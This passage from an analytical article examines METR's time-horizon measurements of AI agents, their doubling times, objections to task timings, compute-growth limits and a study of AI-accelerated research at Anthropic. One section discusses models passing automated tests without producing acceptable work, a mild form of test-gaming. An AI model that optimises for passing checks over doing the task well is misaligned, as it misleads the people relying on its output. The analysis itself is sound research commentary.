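| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | about 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | at least 16 hours | 4 hours | at least 4 |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by a third. The Decoder inferred that Claude Opus 4.5 was mainly better at longer tasks. Those two models alone would give a doubling time of about 17 months at 80% success. The 80% horizon then grew ninefold in the roughly four months to Claude Mythos Preview. Over the year from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon doubled about three and a half times, or roughly every 100 days, and the 50% horizon doubled at least 3.4 times.

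The change of suite and METR's correction of its fitting error account for some of the late jump. Fewer failures on very easy tasks may account for some of it too.

At least one reader misjudged the shape of the trend because of the pause. In the discussion under tdo's post, the user β-redex took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. That curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025, and β-redex could not see how any model would improve on GPT-5 enough by then. No model did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours a few months later. GPT-5's result was weak evidence against the curve because it was a single month's figure, and the curve's nearly correct date is also only weak evidence in its favor.

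Over a longer period, growth in the 80% horizon looks much more like growth in the 50% horizon. Naam reads METR's chart as showing the 80% horizon rising from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours in early 2026. If "a few" means two to five, it doubled about every six months, close to METR's 196 days for the 50% horizon.

The definition of 80% success changes the level of the horizon trend far more than its slope. In the Bayesian re-analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks drawn at random, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. METR estimated about 15 minutes. The two definitions give parallel trends, so an analyst can use either to estimate a doubling time but cannot combine them in one trend line.

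### The TH2 update

By mid-2026, the best models were too capable for TH1.1 to measure well. On 20 November 2026, METR published results on TH2, which has longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the update also included tests of judgement, on which models did worse.

Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days) across TH1.1 and TH2, which is tenfold growth a year. This is between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, and much shorter than the seven-month doubling time of the older trend. The results on longer tasks therefore don't show a return to the old growth rate, and they don't support a doubling time as short as 89 days.

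A line across two suites has a weakness that a line on one suite does not. If TH2 gives longer horizons than TH1.1 would have given for the same models, the newest part of the line moves up and growth looks too fast. Suppose models are spread evenly over T years, the latest share q of them have horizons only from the new suite, and that suite multiplies every horizon by c. The fitted line then gains

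6q(1 − q) × log₂ c / T

extra doublings a year. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between TH1 and TH1.1, so a factor of 1.5 or 2 is realistic. With a quarter of the models on the new suite and a period of three and a half years, removing a factor of 1.5 would change the doubling time from 3.6 to 3.8 months, and removing a factor of 2 would change it to 4.0.

The estimated doubling time is less robust over a shorter period. If the period is 21 months and half the models were measured on the new suite, removing a factor of 2 from their horizons would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.8.

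An analyst can correct for a constant factor by running several models on both suites and adding the average difference in log₂ h to the regression. This does not help if the error grows with task length. If METR overestimates the longest tasks more than the shorter ones, each new model's measured horizon is inflated slightly more than the last one's because the new model reaches longer tasks. TH2 is more exposed to this error than the earlier suites because few people can be timed on work that lasts for weeks. The most useful check would be to time people on even a few of the longest tasks and refit the trend with the corrected lengths.

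## Testing whether the horizon trend holds on other work

METR measures horizons on self-contained technical tasks that a program can score. As Lee points out, tasks in a real workplace are often tied to other tasks, depend on other people and have goals that change partway through. On such work, both the length of the horizon and its growth rate could be different. If horizons on some other kind of work are shorter by a factor c but double equally fast, that work lags behind METR's tasks by a constant amount of time:

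lag = D × log₂ c

If horizons double every four months, a horizon 50 times shorter on other work means a lag of just under two years. The lag keeps growing if horizons on that work double more slowly.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for such differences within their own suite. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder than a typical benchmark task, and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. The factors reflect differences that Witkin quotes from the paper. In METR's tasks, models rarely have to conserve resources, a single mistake seldom ruins an attempt, and the environment changes little unless the model acts on it. No other agents compete or cooperate with the model.

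No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result, because these tasks are closer to real work. The low success rates suggest that messiness shortens time horizons, but they can't be converted directly into horizons, because each rate averages over tasks of very different lengths. The paper's evidence on growth was more encouraging, since success rates on the two halves improved at similar speeds. But the test covers a limited range of messiness, because even the messiest tasks in the suite are scored automatically.

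### Fixes to real software

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of automated tests. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with every 207 days on their own suite.

Much of this difference may come from how the two benchmarks define task length. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), the SWE-bench lengths come from annotations OpenAI collected, which estimate how long an engineer who already knows the code would need. METR instead times newcomers, who first have to learn how the project works, and this takes about as long for a small fix as for a large one.

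Suppose a newcomer needs 30 minutes to learn the project. A fix that takes an engineer who knows the code 5 minutes would take the newcomer 35 minutes, and a 4-hour fix would take 4.5 hours. The range between these two fixes covers 5.6 doublings in the engineer's time but 2.9 in the newcomer's. If models' time horizon doubled every 70 days across this range in the engineer's time, it would double every 133 days on average in the newcomer's time.

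### Nine other benchmarks

For its July 2025 comparison, METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. It mostly reused published scores instead of testing the models itself.

Where a benchmark reported results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks, METR could fit both the horizon and the slope of the logistic curve. An overall score is not enough to determine both, so for benchmarks that reported only that, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR then found the horizon at which the curve's average predicted success rate matched the score.

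For example, suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take 4 minutes and half take 64. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of 16 minutes, whatever the slope. A model that scores 80% has a horizon of 128 minutes with METR's assumed slope, but only 82 minutes if the true slope is twice as steep. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with an unusually steep slope. The assumed slope made the estimated horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini much too long and the estimated growth in horizons too fast.

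| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | separate method | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | |

Time horizons for computer use are much shorter than for software tasks but seem to be growing at a similar rate, and METR puts them about two years behind. Poor tools may be part of the reason. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found that 75% of the failed attempts it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The evidence on growth is weak because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It estimated task lengths from human demonstrations,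 dividing every length by people's average success rate of 72%.

Self-driving is the clearest exception to the growth trend, with a time horizon that doubles every 20 months. Over the same period, a software horizon that doubles every four months would grow 32-fold, so the ratio of the software horizon to the self-driving horizon would grow 16-fold.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But benchmark developers tend to choose subjects where they expect progress soon, which would favour fast-growing domains. METR also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, mostly require skills that these benchmarks don't test. AI can be much further behind on physical work. A later note for METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

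The mix of subjects can affect results within METR's suite too. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long. There were only six such tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in cybersecurity.

### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

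Questions about videos failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but that figure is a poor measure of the questions' difficulty. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't usually require more steps than questions about short ones. People can also skip through a video, so its length doesn't reliably show how long they need to answer a question.

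On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with the price of a job, although price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs. This surprised METR because the work seems similar to its own tasks. But price also depends on things other than time, so the time humans need might still predict success.

### Solutions that pass tests but fail review

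Automatic tests can accept work that a person would reject. In follow-up work, METR found that performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the quality of the whole result.

Even a moderate rejection rate can shorten a horizon considerably. If reviewers reject a third of the solutions that pass the tests, a model needs a 75% pass rate to produce acceptable work half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8 reaches that rate only on tasks of about 30 minutes or less. If reviewers rejected more than half of the passing solutions at every task length, the model would have no 50% horizon.

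The doubling time would not change if the rejection rate and the slope were the same for all models. If reviewers reject fewer solutions from newer models, horizons for acceptable work grow faster than METR's. If models get better at passing tests without getting better at the rest of the job, these horizons grow more slowly than METR's.

One reason to expect the second is that developers can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice at such tasks. According to the note for METR, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on to avoid overestimating real-world performance, and building such tasks is hard.

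### Judgement and open-ended research

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement in the November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results show that performance is low, but not how fast it is improving. If no model has produced a useful evaluation, a growth rate can't be calculated, and the first success could be near or far off. The results are still a reason not to assume that progress on coding carries over to choosing research directions, where success can take months to judge and reinforcement learning is harder to use. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed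 to understand them.

METR has also used budgets to compare AI agents with people on open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

METR tested whether the trend holds on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, which would cost roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based the estimate of hours on interviews with two leading contributors and on an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each step.

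Six models started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's rate. The newer models did better than the older ones, but an analyst cannot calculate a doubling time from a starting value of zero. The test was also hard, because volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements.

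### Research work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that horizons on real research are much shorter than METR's and grow more slowly. Using data published by Google and OpenAI, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

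Naam calculates that the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated these benchmark horizons, roughly nine and six hours, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The gap is smaller with a measured horizon. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours, or 15 times the 16 minutes at OpenAI.

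Familiarity with the work could explain much of the remaining gap. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so if OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long those researchers take, they will be shorter than METR's, which are based on newcomers' times. Naam says the difference could be as much as tenfold, which would account for most of a 15-fold gap but not for a 33-fold or 41-fold gap.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, enough to roughly estimate how fast the time horizon grows. The horizons below come from placing each range at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve through the two success rates.

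| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work took longer to double than the 3.6 months in METR's November update, but less time than the seven months in the older trend. Growth at 80% success looks much slower, as Naam says.

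The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to under eight. The 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam had a fuller series, but his claim about slow growth covers only June to October. METR's trend predicts little more than one doubling in that time, so a twofold error could hide that growth. Google published data for only one period, so its data provide no evidence on growth.

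OpenAI's measurements also differ from METR's in how tasks are chosen, which affects the comparison. METR checks that someone can complete each task and gives every model on a suite the same tasks. The researchers in OpenAI's measurements choose tasks because they need the results, and they may give agents harder ones as the agents improve. That would lower the success rate and make progress look slower than it is. Researchers might instead learn which requests agents handle well and make more of those, which would make progress look faster than it is.

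METR's scores come mostly from automatic tests, while OpenAI describes its success rates as estimates. Both measure only what agents do on their own, so an agent that finishes a job after one correction from a researcher doesn't count as an autonomous success, even though it may save a lot of time.

Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore raise or lower the overall success rate even if the agents did not change.

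Data from Anthropic suggest faster progress but are harder to check. In a report on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that the index it used covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot judge how far the improvement carried over to messier work.

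### Witkin's objections to the task times

METR's defenders often argue that errors in task times change all the horizons by the same factor and do not affect the growth rate. Witkin disagrees, arguing that experts could not do a task of a few seconds much faster than METR's contractors did, but might do a long one in far less time.

Suppose an expert would need one minute for the tasks METR estimates at one minute, but only one hour for those it estimates at eight hours, and the error grows steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling in METR's estimates would then be 0.66 of a doubling in the expert's time, so a doubling time of 207 days would become 312 days.

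The limited evidence on familiarity with the code goes against Witkin's argument. In METR's four comparisons of contractors with maintainers, the gap was smallest on the issue that took the maintainer longest. SWE-bench Verified uses time estimates for engineers who know the code, and it gives a shorter doubling time than METR's suite. Neither result covers tasks that take many hours, so Witkin could still be right about those.

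He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, at $50 to $100 plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so most people could earn more by working slowly. This may well have made the recorded task times too long, but it didn't necessarily change the doubling time.

Finally, Witkin worries that models had seen some of the tasks in training. He identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in the original suite, of which eleven had public solutions and another ten were public without solutions. If newer models learned more from this material than older ones did, horizons would seem to grow faster than they really did. METR's later check with private tasks changed most horizons by only 5% to 10%. But METR counted fewer than a fifth of the HCAST tasks in TH1.1 as public for that check, a much smaller share than Witkin's count suggests for the original suite.

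### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

A more basic objection is that no measure of AI capability has a scale like a thermometer's, where a rise of one degree means the same amount of warming at any temperature. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but an improvement from 20% to 30% may be much easier or harder than one from 80% to 90%. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness, because the size of its points depends on assuming that scores on every benchmark rise with ability along the same S-shaped curve.

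The time horizon isn't a scale of capability, even though its unit is familiar. A model's horizon follows closely from the share of METR's tasks it completes, with every 6 percentage points adding about one doubling. Those shares rise in fairly straight lines on a chart, but the same results look explosive when plotted as hours of human work.

The exponential growth in horizons may arise partly because the time people need appears to multiply with each step up in difficulty. Steady gains in a model's ability would then produce exponential gains in its horizon. METR's horizons were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Treating hours as units of capability would lead to the strange conclusion that this single new version brought more progress than the entire history of AI before it.

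This is a strong argument against the claim that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable. It doesn't undermine the claim that models can now complete half of METR's tasks of a certain length, because that is true on any scale. The objection matters more for forecasts, because an analyst who extends a straight line has to choose the scale on which progress is steady, and another scale could give a different date.

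The same objection applies to the faster growth since 2024. METR's suite combines one-step SWAA tasks with much longer HCAST tasks. If HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than SWAA tasks do, steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from SWAA to HCAST tasks. The Epoch index could show a similar acceleration because many new reasoning benchmarks appeared just as developers began to train reasoning models. The agreement between the two measures would then be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

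The original paper gives some evidence that combining the task sets had only a small effect on the measured growth rate. METR found that without the SWAA tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate from 2019 to 2025.

### What METR claims for the trend

In the note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors stands by the rate of improvement that the paper found on software and research tasks. The author considers the slope of the long-run trend much more important than any particular model's horizon.

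The note does not claim that the same horizon applies to other work. It also acknowledges a possible selection bias, because METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within a year or two.

According to the author, some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. To work out how much faster research would go, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work themselves. The author suggests getting these times from screen recordings or coding-tool logs.

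## Projecting compute growth and its effect on the horizon trend

Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes will continue. For training compute, analysts can split the growth into parts and estimate how long each can last. The effect of a compute slowdown on time horizons is harder to predict, because horizons also depend on better methods, which AI now helps develop.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

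Leaving utilisation aside, a training run's compute is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models released since 2018. To define a factor's share of the growth, it divides the logarithm of that factor's yearly rate by the sum of the three logarithms. The shares and the last column below follow from its median rates.

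| Factor | Growth per year (80% interval) | Share of growth | Compute growth if this factor stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50x–1.91x) | 41% | 2.2x a year |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x (1.36x–1.48x) | 27% | 2.6x a year |
| Length of the run | 1.53x (1.37x–1.71x) | 33% | 2.4x a year |

Utilisation also seems to have risen, by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out. Higher utilisation could not add much to compute growth for long, since a developer already at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5.

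Run length is the factor most certain to stop growing. A three-month run that lengthened 1.53x a year would last more than two years after five years of growth. Long before that, the developer would do better to start later with more and faster chips. Suppose a model is due on a fixed date, and the chips and methods available at the start of the run improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of L years then delivers an amount of useful computation proportional to

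L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If only the number and speed of chips increase, at the rates in the table, g is 0.87 and the best length is about 14 months. If training methods also improve by the equivalent of a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, g is 2.12 and the best length is under six months. These figures are only a rough guide, because a developer who can add chips or change methods partway through can sensibly train for longer.

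Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth slows by a third on a log scale. Epoch AI's rate of 5x a year for frontier language models would fall to 2.9x a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 7.7.

### The supply of chips

Further growth would then have to come from the chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total AI computing capacity was growing 3.3x a year. The two figures can both be right, because the first describes a flow of new chips and the second a stock of chips in use. After a surge in sales, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a few years, as in this invented example, in which no chips wear out:

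| Year | Sold that year | Total in use | Growth in sales | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5x | 6x |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5x | 3.1x |
| 4 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 2.5x | 2.7x |
| 5 | 15.6 | 25.6 | 2.5x | 2.6x |

If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in total capacity will fall towards 2.5x a year. A forecaster who assumes 3.3x growth will continue would overestimate future capacity, even though 3.3x was correct when Epoch AI measured it.

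The compute used in the largest training run can grow faster than the world's chip capacity, because it also depends on the run's share of that capacity and on how long the run lasts. If capacity grows 2.5x a year and the largest run's compute grows 5x, the product of share and length has to double every year. The share needs to grow only 1.3x a year while runs lengthen 1.53x a year, but it would have to double every year if runs stopped lengthening.

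That can't go on for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each company's largest run stayed the same fraction of its total compute, two doublings would take their combined share to between 80% and 120%. A company could instead move compute from experiments into its largest run. If the run uses a tenth of the company's research compute, this could raise the run's compute tenfold, but only once. At 5x a year, a tenfold increase covers less than a year and a half of growth.

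### Money and power

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's is growing 3x. If Anthropic's growth continued at 4x, its annual rate of spending would rise from about $40 billion to $640 billion in two years and to more than $2.5 trillion in three.

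So far revenue has kept pace. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Part of the speed-up came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, because it had been growing about 10x a year while OpenAI grew 3x to 4x. Todd was unsure whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it had no more market share to take from OpenAI.

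Power demand grows with the number of chips. If each chip drew the same power, the power needed for the largest run would grow 1.69x a year, or almost 14-fold in five years. Developers also have to find much of that power in one place, or connect several sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Multiplying this by the 1.53x annual growth in run length gives 5x, the same as the growth in training compute. The match may be a coincidence, since the two trends cover different years, but it suggests that if runs stopped lengthening, a developer using one site could increase training compute by about 3.3x a year.

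Training also uses chips that companies need to serve paying customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company short of chips can postpone a large training run more easily than it can turn customers away.

### Why the two trends correlate

Horizons and training compute have both grown exponentially, so a chart of one against the other looks impressive whether or not compute causes longer horizons. If

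log C = a + bt and log h = c + dt

where C is training compute and h is the horizon, then eliminating t gives

log h = constant + (d/b) × log C

When training compute and time horizons both grow exponentially, the log of the horizon plotted against the log of compute is a straight line. If compute grows 5x a year and horizons grow 3.4x, the line's slope d/b, the ratio of the horizon's exponential growth rate to compute's, is 0.76, so each tenfold increase in compute goes with a horizon 5.8 times longer. Anthropic's spending, or any other quantity that rose exponentially over those years, would have fitted about as well as compute.

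A better test uses models whose compute departs from the trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. If horizons depended only on compute, with an exponent of 0.76, these models' horizons would have been at most 2.3 times as long as GPT-4's. The longest horizons actually rose from about 4 minutes to about 3 hours, so most of the increase came from something other than training compute.

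Algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods, is the most obvious other possible cause of longer time horizons. Developers also spent more compute on experiments to find those methods and on reinforcement learning, much of which training totals leave out. Kwa and colleagues note that models such as o1 and o3 also began to use more compute at inference, while working on a task. All of these factors increased at the same time as training compute, so a regression of horizon on training compute alone attributes their effects to training compute.

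Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of capability, but the growth rate Epoch AI estimates for training compute did not rise over the same period.

### A model that links horizons to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how much of the horizon trend depends on compute. They assume that the horizon is some function F of training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A, which rises as methods improve:

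h = F(A × C)

Methods improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) × E^λ

The exponent φ is positive, which means that each further percentage improvement takes more experiments than the last. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^φ. This ratio settles down when A^φ grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/φ) × growth of E

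Growth here means the rate of change of the logarithm. If training and experiments keep the same proportions of total research compute, both grow at its rate, and

growth of h = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and methods stay the same. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A fall in compute growth from 5x a year to 2.2x, for example, would double the horizon's doubling time.

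Most of the evidence for a constant γ is indirect. Whitfill and colleagues argue that if γ had been changing, it would be hard to explain why compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They also tested for a constant γ within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and compute, but their developers trained them with nearly the same methods at about the same time. A relationship between compute and horizons within a family therefore can't be explained by both rising over time.

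The Llama horizons come from runs on METR's tasks, done less carefully than METR usually does them, and other horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark. Horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which left the largest with relatively little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

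The estimated γ is 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The raw trends gave a factor of 5.8, and most of the difference is presumably due to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues use the same γ to estimate algorithmic progress. They divide the growth rate of horizons by γ to get the growth rate of A × C, then subtract the growth rate of training compute. The result is 3.5x a year, close to an earlier estimate from language-model research. But the 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x, and γ comes from only two model families, both trained before developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning.

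### The projected delays

To forecast with the model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. The press has reported OpenAI's spending forecasts through 2030. If computing per dollar improves steadily, those forecasts imply that compute will grow at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. In this projection, the 50% horizon reaches one month of work in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than it would under the old trend.

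The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because more of its growth still has to happen after the slowdown. If the horizon doubles every seven months and the growth rate of compute then halves, each later doubling takes 14 months and adds seven months to the delay. An 80% horizon that is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon needs 2.3 more doublings to reach the same length, which adds about 16 months to the delay.

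If γ falls as compute rises, the delays grow considerably. Whitfill and colleagues refitted the Llama and Qwen results with a curve that lets γ fall, which fitted slightly better. With that curve, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven. They don't consider the evidence decisive because it comes from only two model families, but a slight bend in the curve that is hard to see in 30 data points can change a forecast by five years.

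### Adding research labour

The most questionable assumption is that only compute limits the search for better methods. If researchers' time also limits it, and AI can do part of their work, then algorithmic progress could continue or even speed up when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without more hardware.

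In an appendix they add labour L to the model, as a second input alongside experiments:

growth of h = γ × [growth of C + (λ/φ) × ((1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L)]

Using estimates for OpenAI, the paper sets α to 0.67 and λ/φ to 0.95, with staff growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The paper concludes that labour makes little difference, but this test counts only human staff as labour.

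The same formula can include AI's contribution by letting L stand for staff multiplied by their productivity. The table gives the long-run doubling time of the horizon in days:

| Growth in research labour | Compute grows 5x a year | Compute grows 2.2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x a year (staff only) | 231 | 411 |
| 3.2x a year (productivity also doubles yearly) | 195 | 310 |
| 8.4x a year | 161 | 231 |

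The first result, 231 days, is reasonably close to METR's original 207 days, although nobody fitted these parameters to that number. If AI doubled researchers' productivity every year, that would offset a little over half of the extra delay from slower compute growth. Research labour would have to grow 8.4x a year to offset all of it.

There is little evidence on productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a note that METR's *Notes* summarises, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. This gain is measured from before AI rather than over one year, so by itself it supports the second row of the table better than the third.

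None of the rows gives a doubling time as short as the 110 days in METR's November 2026 update, and neither does the original version of the model. A 110-day doubling time means horizons grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so this would require research compute to grow roughly tenfold a year too. Epoch AI's figures for spending growth are far lower, at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic, and cheaper computing is unlikely to make up the difference.

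One explanation is that reasoning models brought a large improvement in methods that the smooth equation for A does not describe. Another is that the formulas give only the long-run rate. When researchers suddenly become more productive, methods immediately improve faster, but this speedup fades as improvements get harder to find. Horizons could therefore grow faster than the rates in the table for a year or two. A newer paper, which Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss in a note for METR, models whether AI's help with research could become strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

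### METR's study of Anthropic

METR looked for that kind of acceleration inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's central result was that, since October 2025, scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

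The result depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that Anthropic's technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models.

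The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but the rate of increase had not risen enough to explain the speed-up. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up as of October. If so, without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

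This is evidence against a model in which only compute matters, but it doesn't refute Whitfill and colleagues' model. Their equation uses all research compute, including compute for experiments, while METR's published statement covers only training. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew much faster than its training compute, compute could still explain part of the acceleration.

The strongest published objection also concerns compute. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, Ord gets a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. He could be right even if METR is also right that compute did not grow faster overall, because a single run can be above the trend without changing it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied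 that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, rather than on the unredacted test scores.

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez says almost every version still showed a roughly twofold speed-up. The speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic with other developers instead of with its own past, so Anthropic may have been catching up. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

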